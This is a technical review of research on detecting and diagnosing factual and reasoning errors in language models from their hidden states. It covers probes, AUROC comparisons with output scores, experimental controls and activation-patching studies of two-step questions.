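*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by where the wrong answer came from. In an associated error, the model gives a wrong answer that it has learned to associate strongly with the subject. For example, it may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. In an unassociated error, the model gives an answer just because it is plausible, as it may when it says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

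To tell associated errors from unassociated ones, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. On 12,293 prompts about facts in Wikidata, a public database, Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

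Inside the model, associated errors closely resembled right answers. For both, attention in the middle layers carried a lot of information from the subject to the last token, whose vector then became specific to the subject. By layer 25, the last-token vectors for different prompts had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2. For unassociated errors the similarity was still about 0.5, so those vectors formed a cluster that a probe could easily find. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from right answers.

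| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

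An overall AUROC can hide a probe's weaker performance on the less common errors. About 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on those and 0.69 on the rest would have an overall AUROC of 0.89.

Associated errors are more common when the subject is well known. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 1% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most viewed subjects, the figures were 14% and 34%. Errors about well-known subjects are rarer overall, but they are harder to detect because a larger share of them are associated errors.

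Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden vectors mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true. Their definition makes this result more likely, because it selects the wrong answers that depend on the subject more than an average right answer does. They acknowledge this, but point out that corrupting the subject's vectors also affected right answers and associated errors in similar ways. This supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because corrupting those vectors removes much of the same information as blocking attention to them. The conclusion is also slightly too strong for the probe on the last token, whose scores of 0.69 and 0.63 are poor but better than guessing.

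The researchers then tried to train Llama to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions that had led to such errors. It also declined 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions that had led to them.

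Associated errors may be the same as many of Orgad and colleagues' consistently incorrect answers, which were about as hard to detect. A strong association with the wrong town would explain why a model answers "Caerleon" 29 times out of 30. Neither team tested this, and Cheang and colleagues didn't check whether the models had also learned the right answers.

### Failures in long reasoning

Many newer models write out long reasoning, called a trace, before each answer. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can be used to identify why and where a trace failed. They gave 35,854 hard maths problems to the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and collected 144,000 traces from each version.

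To label the failed traces, they cut each one into steps of at least 400 tokens. They then restarted the model from the bare problem and from about 60% of the steps, usually 8 times from each point and sometimes 16. The share of restarts that reached the right answer determines the failure type:

- A problem is beyond the model if the share is never above 10%, from the start or from any later point.
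- A failure is fixable by retrying if the share is still above 10% at the last point tested.
- A trace is ruined by one step if the share is above 10% at some point, then drops to 10% or less and never recovers.

Here is an invented example, with 8 restarts from each point:

| Failure type | Bare problem | After step 2 | After step 4 | After step 6 | After step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the model | 0 right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
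| Fixable by retrying | 4 right | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Ruined by one step | 4 right | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the fatal step is step 6. The drop at step 2 doesn't count because the model could still succeed after step 4.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, about 53% of the failures were on problems beyond its ability, 38% were caused by one bad step and 9% could be fixed by retrying. Some problems in the largest group may only have needed more tokens, since each restart was limited to 4,096 and the original attempts had about 16,000.

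The main probe was a small transformer trained to predict from the vectors in layers 23 and 24 whether the final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models, only slightly better than the 0.77–0.78 of a classifier that used features of the text. The researchers counted a failure as missed if the probe gave the answer at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Failure type | Missed, 4 billion parameters | Missed, 8 billion parameters |
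|---|---|---|
| Beyond the model | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Ruined by one step | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Fixable by retrying | 49.0% | 46.6% |

Overall, the probe missed about 78% of the larger model's failures despite its AUROC of 0.81. Only about 17% of that model's traces were wrong, so even a suspicious trace was often more likely to be right than wrong. A stricter cut-off would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms.

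The probe still missed the larger model's ruined traces more often than its fixable ones, by 12.5 percentage points, after the researchers accounted for trace length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the chance of success at the start. But this pattern depends on how they trained the probe. Given a random ruined trace and a random fixable one, the main probe rated the ruined one as more likely to be right 76% of the time. Another probe, trained on the success rates of the restarts, did so only 40% of the time with vectors from the same layers. The two probes differed in several other ways, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the order.

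Subhnil and colleagues also tried to distinguish problems that were too hard for the model from those where one step had ruined the trace. For the larger model, a classifier using hidden vectors had an AUROC of 0.646, below the 0.666 of the best baseline without them. The AUROC was 0.721 with features from a transcoder, a separate network that approximates a feed-forward update using many features, few of which are active at once. Hidden vectors may therefore contain useful information that is hard to extract with a simple probe.

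Finding the fatal step was harder still. The researchers compared their probes with a rule that ignores the content of the trace and always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through. The rule works fairly well because fatal steps typically come 70–75% of the way through. For the smaller model, it came within two steps of the fatal one in 46.9% of 2,289 ruined traces. A probe trained specifically to find that step averaged 46.3% and didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. For the larger model, the only probe they tested scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

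The average of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one version of the training, so the vectors probably contain some information about the fatal step. Two flaws in the data may have hidden more of it. For about half the traces, the vector stored for the final step came from an earlier step. The labels are also noisy, because 8 restarts are too few to measure a success rate precisely.

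Restarting the model is slower than using a probe, but it directly tests whether the trace can still be saved. In a simulated search on the smaller model, Subhnil and colleagues located the fatal step to within two steps in 80.4% of ruined traces, using an average of 6.6 restart points per trace. The 80.4% figure is probably too optimistic because the search reused the restarts that had produced the labels.

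## Do hidden vectors reveal more than the output does?

A probe can detect errors and still add little, because the output may contain the same information. If a user can see that the model gave its answer a probability of 0.3, a probe that rates the answer as doubtful isn't much help. Orgad and colleagues' probe on the exact answer token detected errors clearly better than token probabilities did for one version of Mistral-7B, but not for the other.

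Diagnosing an error depends in part on how much the hidden vectors reveal beyond the output. If the output scores rank the right answer highly, a new prompt or threshold may be enough to produce it. If only the hidden vectors contain the right answer, recovering it requires access to the model's internals. Researchers disagree about which case is more common, partly because they compare hidden vectors with different parts of the output.

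### Hidden knowledge as a ranking

The main evidence for hidden knowledge comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They score many candidate answers to one question and count how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one:

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

K is like an AUROC for a single question, so a score can't raise K by recognizing which questions are hard. A tie counts as zero, unlike in an AUROC. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if some score based on its hidden vectors gives a higher average K than every score based on its output.

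They compared a probe with three output scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it. The table shows Gemma 2 9B's scores for "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability | Length-adjusted | P(True) | Probe |
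|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" outranks three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" outranks two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so its K is 1. It gives every answer less than a 50% chance of being right, but this doesn't affect K, which measures only the ranking.

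The full study used about 1,700 closed-book questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it was missing. The probe had the highest average K for all three models and all four types of question. It beat the best output score by 14% for Llama 3 8B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 57% for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 40%. These are relative figures, so a rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7 would be a 40% gain. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, the probe's advantage was 12.5%.

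For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This knowledge is hard to use because someone has to supply the right answer before the probe can rank it. When the probe chose only among the models' own answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable answer. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the reference answer was added to the candidates. Gekhman and colleagues left P(True), their best output score, out of this comparison.

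The probe's accuracy doesn't come from facts it memorized in training. The training and test questions had no subjects or answers in common. On a balanced test, the probe was right 64% of the time, while classifiers that used only the words of the question and answer, or the model's starting vectors for those words, were right about 50% of the time.

A bigger problem is that the definition requires comparing the probe with every possible output score, but the researchers tried only three. They describe the measured gap as a lower bound because a better probe might find more knowledge. But a better output score might also find more, which would shrink the gap. The probe also had the advantage of training on labelled answers to 2,000 questions, while the output scores had no training.

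### The gain over a trained output baseline

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* gives the output the same training as the hidden vectors and measures

gain = AUROC(output + hidden vectors) − AUROC(output)

The output baseline consists of five classifiers, which use the identity of the answer, its length and format, its text, its token scores and agreement with other sampled answers, and the prompt. A sixth classifier combines their predictions. The researchers then retrain the sixth classifier with one extra input, the prediction of a probe on hidden vectors about 70% of the way through the network.

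Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B answered cybersecurity questions. In the open task, the models had to give the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness from its description. In the multiple-choice task, they chose from lettered options, and the baseline included the model's full response.

| Model and task | Output | Hidden vectors | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
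| Llama, open | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

A different way of extracting the hidden vectors raised Qwen's gain on the open task to 0.004 as well.

The open task is a poor guide to open questions in general. An answer counted as wrong only if it contained a number that doesn't exist in the catalogue, and the same numbers could appear in both training and test data. For Qwen, the number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, so the hidden vectors had almost no room to improve on it.

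One way to allow for this is to divide the gain by the gap between the output's AUROC and a perfect 1. The hidden vectors closed 14–17% of that gap in all four rows, so the gains of 0.004 and 0.039 differ mostly because the output's AUROC was already closer to 1 in the first case.

The gain also depends on how complete the baseline is, and a weak baseline can make it large. Llama usually explains its multiple-choice answers, and when the baseline included only the chosen option instead of the full explanation, the gain rose from 0.039 to 0.060. Removing the token scores and the agreement between samples also increased the gain but made the combined detector worse.

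The gain also depends on the probe. Replacing logistic regression with a small neural network cut Qwen's multiple-choice gain from 0.029 to 0.005, measured against the baseline without the full response. The formula gives the gain for one probe, which may be less than the hidden vectors could provide.

### Benchmarks where the output does better

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, conclude that hidden vectors mostly don't reveal more than the output does. They average the hidden vectors of right answers to 50 labelled questions, then subtract the average for wrong answers to get a direction. The further a candidate answer's vector lies along this direction, the more likely the answer is to be right.

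They tried this on 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters and three multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU. In all 36 combinations, the direction was less accurate than the best method based on the probabilities of the lettered options, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points. With 200 labelled questions instead of 50, the gap was still 8.2 to 12.8 points. A logistic-regression probe did about as well as the direction.

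But the direction did better in 34 of the 36 combinations than cloze scoring, which ignores the letters and compares how probable the model finds the wording of each answer. So the same hidden vectors can look better or worse than the output, depending on which output score a researcher chooses. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar difference between output scores, with P(True) doing better than the probability of the wording in every case. Asking a model to choose or check an answer may bring out knowledge that its probabilities for free-text answers don't reflect.

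These results don't rule out a gain from combining hidden vectors with the output. In the cybersecurity study, hidden vectors alone did worse than the output on the open task, but combining the two did slightly better than the output alone. Armstrong and colleagues tested whether the direction could replace the output, which is a harder test than whether it could improve on the output when added to it.

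The exception is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The direction was more accurate than the output on this benchmark in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. The advantage disappeared for Qwen2.5-14B. The TruthfulQA direction also had almost nothing in common with the directions from the other three benchmarks, which were largely similar to one another.

A direction calculated from the answers without the questions kept 96% of the accuracy on TruthfulQA. It could also separate true statements from false ones without further training. Armstrong and colleagues infer that the direction mostly detects whether the answer's text is true, and that larger models make better use of this information in their outputs.

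Differences in wording could explain part of the advantage. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested how well word overlap between right and wrong answers could distinguish them without hidden vectors, and found an AUROC of 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Their measure uses the reference answer, so an ordinary text classifier might not do as well. The transfer to other true and false statements also suggests that wording isn't the whole explanation.

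### A model's own vectors and another model's

If a model's hidden vectors contain private information about what it knows, they should predict its errors better than another model's vectors do. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea by fine-tuning language models to predict whether answers would be right. Llama3-70B predicted its own success on MMLU questions with 77.6% accuracy, while Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's success with 78.2% accuracy.

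These two figures are weak evidence, because Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been just as accurate. AUROCs are more informative. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the past answers of eight models predicted Llama 3.1 8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.890. The same Qwen model scored 0.857 when trained only on Llama's answers. P(True), which is Llama's untrained judgment of its own answers, scored 0.807.

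In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B and stored each model's hidden vectors at the last token of the question, before the model answered. To compare these vectors, they trained probes to predict whether a model such as Llama would answer correctly, using either its own vectors or another model's.

Over all the questions, a model's own vectors had no consistent advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that an advantage existed but was hidden by agreement between the models. On factual questions, any two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time. At that rate, a probe on Qwen's vectors that predicted Qwen's success perfectly would also predict Llama's success correctly on 80 out of 100 questions, without any information from Llama, and incorrectly on the other 20.

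The researchers therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where the two models' results differed. A probe trained only on the questions where the results differed could have learned to reverse the other model's signal. In this test, a model's own vectors did better than the other model's in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets, but not on two sets of maths problems.

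The reported advantage of about 5% means that the model's own vectors closed about 5% of the gap between the other model's AUROC and 1, not that they raised AUROC by 0.05. In a second version of the test, which added Qwen3-32B, the statistically significant gains were only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a gain of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the gap, so the AUROC must have risen from about 0.50 to 0.53. On questions where the models disagree, even a model's own vectors predict its errors hardly better than guessing.

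The selection of questions also puts the other model at a disadvantage, because any information in its vectors about its own success favors the wrong prediction on every question in the test. The result is still evidence that hidden vectors contain information specific to one model, but it probably overstates how much a user would gain from having the right model's vectors.

Ashuach and colleagues explain the difference between facts and maths by what makes a question hard for a model. Whether a model can recall a fact depends on what it stored in training, which another model's vectors don't show. The difficulty of a maths problem depends more on the problem itself, which every model receives. The advantage on facts appeared only from around layer 10 to 15 and then grew, which fits this explanation. Cheang and colleagues found a possible trace of recall in the same layers of Llama 3 8B.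 The subject's hidden vectors were about 5% shorter when the model gave an answer unrelated to the subject than when it recalled the right one.

The probes may largely detect whether the model is familiar with the topic, rather than whether it knows the particular answer. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, ran the model on those, and trained probes on the resulting vectors. The probes kept 54–75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets.

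When the prompt includes a passage, the answer-writing model's own hidden vectors may matter even less. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects unsupported answers from the hidden vectors of a separate model that reads the text. Leaving one answer-writing model out of the training data reduced the AUROC by only about 0.02. The separate model can check the answer against the passage, so it doesn't need the information stored in the answer-writing model.

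### A model that always says yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), Villuri, Shaik and Doboli gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a possible conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did. The others each contained one change that made them invalid, such as an added "not" or two swapped nouns. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50% and its answers gave no information about which conclusions were valid.

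A probe on the model's hidden vectors separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The researchers used 30 argument structures and always tested the probe on one that was absent from its training data.

The answer margin, here the score of "YES" minus the score of "NO", also contained most of this information. Its AUROC was 0.887 without a probe or training. When the model must choose one of the two words, it answers "YES" if the margin is above 0. Every margin was positive, so it would always choose "YES". The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above 0.

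The following invented margins show how the ranking can be good while the answers are useless:

| | Margins | Answers with threshold 0 | Answers with threshold 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid conclusions | 4.0, 3.6, 3.1, 2.7 | 4 YES | 3 YES, 1 NO |
| Invalid conclusions | 3.2, 2.6, 2.3, 1.9 | 4 YES | 1 YES, 3 NO |
| Accuracy | | 50% | 75% |

The valid conclusion has the larger margin in 14 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. Raising the threshold from 0 to 2.9 doesn't change the order of the margins, but it increases the number of correct answers from four to six out of eight. Three invalid conclusions now correctly get a "NO", and one valid conclusion now wrongly gets a "NO".

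Villuri and colleagues did the same with the real margins. They chose a single threshold, about 2.93, using 29 of the argument structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labelled answers, but it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid.

### Three diagnoses from three measurements

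The three measurements are the accuracy of the answers, the AUROC of the margin and the AUROC of a probe. The model calculates the margin from its final hidden vector, and the margin alone determines a forced choice between "YES" and "NO". Each step can lose information about the right answer but can't add any. If the answers are no better than guessing, there are three possibilities:

| Diagnosis | Answers | Margin | Probe | Where the information is lost | What could help |
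|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | about 50% | high | high | between the margin and the answer | a new threshold or prompt |
| Concealed | about 50% | about 0.5 | high | between the hidden vectors and the margin | access to the hidden vectors |
| Absent | about 50% | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | no sign that the model had it | more training or a different model |

The small Qwen model is mostly miscalibrated. The probe's lead of 0.076 over the margin suggests that a little information is also concealed.

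Miscalibration is a readout problem in the sense used above, because it can be fixed without changing the trained model. An "absent" result doesn't show whether the data or the architecture caused the error. It also depends on the probe, because a linear classifier could miss information that a more complex one would find.

The researchers tested whether the method could show that a model lacks the answer, using a maze task in which an ant makes a series of moves on a grid. The model had to say whether a given pair of coordinates was the ant's final position. The false positions were the true endpoints of other questions, so the coordinates alone didn't show whether a position was correct. With four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to chance. With two or three moves, they scored 0.587 and 0.704, so the model had computed some of the answers, but the margin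 didn't reflect much of that information.

One result doesn't fit any of the three diagnoses. When the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the margin's AUROC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options, which means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed. Changing the threshold can't fix this, but reversing the sign of the margin would give an AUROC of 0.97.

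### How far the threshold repair goes

Larger models had less need of the repair:

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy of free answers | Margin | Probe | Accuracy with a fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |

The largest model's free answers were worse than the 4-billion-parameter model's for a different reason. In 113 of 1,200 cases, its response contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Reading the margin directly avoids this problem.

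The probe's lead over the margin shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 as the models grew. But the probe still provided some useful information, since it was right about 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model judged wrongly.

Adding worked examples to the prompt had much the same effect as changing the threshold. With four examples, the smallest model's average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above 0 to 0.01, and its accuracy rose to about 82%. The order of the margins stayed broadly similar (rank correlation 0.79). Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 90%, more than any threshold could achieve, so the reasoning probably added information.

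A threshold fitted to one prompt may fail on another. Accuracy was only 63–75% when the researchers moved a threshold between phrasings whose average margins differed by about two standard deviations. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, labels and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from 0 (Spearman correlation −0.93). The margins' ranking changed much less.

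The probe's high score also doesn't mean that the model checked every argument. A probe on vectors from a run without the premises still scored 0.817, presumably because some false conclusions sounded implausible. When the false conclusion used the same words with the roles exchanged, the score dropped to 0.592 without the premises but was 0.915 with them, which is better evidence of reasoning from the premises.

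All these tests use artificial yes/no tasks and models with at most 8 billion parameters. A free-text answer has no single margin to shift, so the method doesn't directly apply to a question such as "Who wrote *The Kill List*?"

### Controls for a probe study

The first control is a classifier that receives only the question. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) warns that a probe may just learn to recognize a question's subject area. If a model is usually wrong about physics, for example, the probe can predict errors by detecting physics questions.

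This control gives very different results for different models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with the best of four classifiers based on the question's text, domain and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden vectors improved prediction of correct answers by about 3 percentage points or less on a new set of 784 questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, they added 21 to 25 points on two existing datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. The Llama result is strong evidence that the vectors contain more than the question's text, but the baseline didn't include token probabilities, which might have closed part of the gap.

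Tests of hidden vectors also need to control for the text of the answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that four of six test collections, as they used them, put both a right and a wrong answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, comparing the text of the two answers was enough for an AUROC of 0.98. Of the two collections without this flaw, the best trained probes reached 0.91 on HaluBench, but all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. The RAGTruth test had only about 100 responses, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

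Even without such a flaw, wrong answers can look different from right ones. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, many of the wrong ones were fragments. Ten simple features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted the 4-billion-parameter model's errors 12 to 13 points better than a probe did.

Researchers can again rule out question difficulty by comparing several answers to the same question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied a model that runs its layers four times for each token. Kirin applied a probe to the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, using only runs in which the model hadn't yet stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. On a second set of puzzles, token confidence and simple facts about the question did about as well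 as the probe.

When Kirin compared a right and a wrong run on the same puzzle, however, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. With 73 pairs, the true figure could be from about 63% to 83%. A separate language model that read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so the text itself contained much of the information. A study that claims to have found information in the hidden vectors that isn't in the output therefore also needs a comparison with a model that reads the text.

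The training and test data must also be kept separate. In earlier work, Kirin split the data at random, so versions of the same item ended up in both sets. Another scorer learned to give the first answer a higher score, because the better answer always came first in the test. Splitting by question and scoring each pair in both orders fixed these problems.

Grading errors can create a false signal even when the split is sound. On one set of maths problems, Kirin's model appeared to be right 60.6% of the time with a 224-token limit. With a 448-token limit, 94.2% of the answers that a program could read were right. A probe trained on the first set of grades would partly learn to detect long solutions. Villuri and colleagues had a similar problem with keyword grading, which accepted 15.7% of the conclusions in one test, while stricter judges accepted 5.5%.

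Finally, researchers should choose the layer without looking at the test results. Kazei took the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines, which favours the probe slightly even if the hidden vectors contain nothing extra. Villuri and colleagues avoided this by choosing the layer using only the training data each time. For the smallest model, they chose layer 18 in all 30 rounds.

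## Changing internal values to find where the answer is lost

A pattern inside a model can accompany wrong answers without causing them. For example, Cheang and colleagues found that a model's vectors for the subject of a question were slightly shorter when its answer was unrelated to that subject. The short vectors might cause these errors, or they might be a side effect of something else, such as a rare name. Researchers can only tell which by changing the vectors' length. If they lengthen the vectors and the answers stay wrong, the short length wasn't causing the errors.

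If disabling an attention head turns a right answer wrong, the right answer depended on that head, but the head may still work properly in the runs that fail. To find the cause of an error, a researcher has to change something in a failed run, see the answer become right, and check that other changes of similar size don't have the same effect.

### A patching experiment step by step

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, use the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to find the linking entity, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. Suppose a model answers "Linda" (the wife of Paul McCartney), although it correctly completes both "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is". A patching experiment could go as follows, with invented numbers:

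1. Run the failed prompt and record the answer margin, here the score of "Yoko" minus the score of "Linda". It is −2.
2. Run a donor prompt that the model answers correctly, "The spouse of John Lennon is", and store the vector of "Lennon" after every layer. The margin is 6.
3. Run the failed prompt again, but after layer 8 replace the vector of "Imagine" with the stored layer-8 vector of "Lennon". The remaining layers run as usual, and the margin is now 4.
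4. Repeat this at other layers, and with an unrelated name such as "Bowie".

The share of the margin that the patch recovers is

recovery = (patched margin − failed margin) / (donor margin − failed margin)

For step 3, this is (4 + 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.75.

| Vector put in place of "Imagine" | Layer | Margin | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lennon" | 8 | 4 | 0.75 |
| "Lennon" | 24 | −1.6 | 0.05 |
| "Bowie" | 8 | −2.4 | −0.05 |

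These results suggest that the model can get from Lennon to Ono if Lennon is present by layer 8, but not if Lennon is first introduced at layer 24. The failure of "Bowie" shows that not just any disturbance at layer 8 would have helped. The error must therefore arise while the model is finding Lennon.

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means the margin matches the donor run's. The answer changes when the margin passes 0, which happens here at a recovery of 0.25. Values above 1 mean the patch moved the margin past the donor's, and negative values mean it moved the margin away from the donor's. The measure is unreliable when the failed and donor margins are close. If they differ by only 0.2, a chance change of 0.3 looks like a recovery of 1.5.

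### Finding the linking entity too late

Biran and colleagues suspected that models often fail because they find the linking entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the knowledge needed for the second step. They built 82,020 two-step prompts from Wikidata. For each of six models, they removed prompts that the model could answer without the starting entity (such as a song title) or without the first relation (such as "performer"). They then compared successful runs with 202 to 595 failed runs per model in which the model had answered each step correctly on its own.

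To test whether the linking entity arrives too late, the researchers invented back-patching, which copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token and resumes the run from there. A linking entity that arrived late can then pass through the layers it missed. The table gives the average layer at which the linking entity first became readable at the end of the first step's description, and the share of wrong answers that back-patching corrected. The lower and upper percentages come from patching two different tokens.

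| Model | Readable, right answers | Readable, wrong answers | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41–42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32–36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39–47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57–58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 56–66% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 62–63% |

Llama 3 8B fits the theory best. In its failed runs, important information moved to the last token at layer 7.5 on average, but the linking entity became readable only at layer 11.9. In successful runs, the entity was readable at layer 8.9 and the information moved at layer 10.2. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the knockouts used to find this information had to destroy a right answer but only had to change the text of a wrong one in some way. This looser criterion for wrong answers could pick out earlier layers.

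The evidence that the linking entity appears later in failed runs is weaker when all six models are considered. The delay was clear in only three of them. Back-patching also had its highest success rate, 66%, in Pythia 6.9B, where the entity appeared slightly earlier in failed runs than in successful ones.

The success rates are also generous, because Biran and colleagues counted an error as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs. Some might succeed by luck, and a user wouldn't know which pair to choose. Biran and colleagues don't present back-patching as a practical fix, and they expect written reasoning to be far more effective.

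Liu and colleagues explain back-patching differently. They found that the final answer is sometimes readable before the linking entity, and they think back-patching restores an early recall of that answer from the prompt as a whole. Biran and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation, because at the last token of Llama 2 13B, the successful patches came mostly from upper layers, where the vector may already contain the answer.

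Liu and colleagues also damaged hidden vectors in runs where the model had answered correctly. In GPT-J, damaging the early-layer vectors of the last few tokens reduced the probability of the right answer more than damaging those of the subject. In Llama3-8B, the subject's vectors mattered much more. Llama3-8B, the stronger model, therefore seems to depend more on working forward from the subject, as Biran and colleagues' theory requires.

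### Later tests of the deadline

More recent experiments support the idea that a linking entity must be present by a certain layer, but they also show other ways models can fail two-step questions. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned models on new facts, such as that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan. The models could repeat the fact, but when asked for the head of state of that person's country, they often named the old country's leader or answered "Japan".

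Shi first tested models without any new facts. He replaced the vector at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of [person]" with the model's vector for the country, taken from the sentence "This is about [country]." This raised accuracy on the second step from 3–6% to 20–26% in the early-to-middle layers but failed in late layers. Naming the country outright gave 22–34%, so replacing the vector in the early-to-middle layers achieved most of the possible gain.

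The same patch also repaired many errors in the fine-tuned models. On 213 two-step questions, inserting the vector of the new country (or other new linking entity) raised accuracy from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. This is much better evidence than a best result from hundreds of layer pairs, because Shi chose the patch's content in advance and compared it with the wrong content.

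In these models, however, the new entity had mostly never replaced the old one, rather than replacing it too late. Even at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers, the vector was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of the questions, compared with 23% before fine-tuning. Training on extra reasoning examples hardly helped, with an accuracy of 27–34% compared with 30% for ordinary fine-tuning. Shi improved accuracy more, to 62–71%, by adding a term to the training objective that pulled the description's vector towards the new entity's vector.

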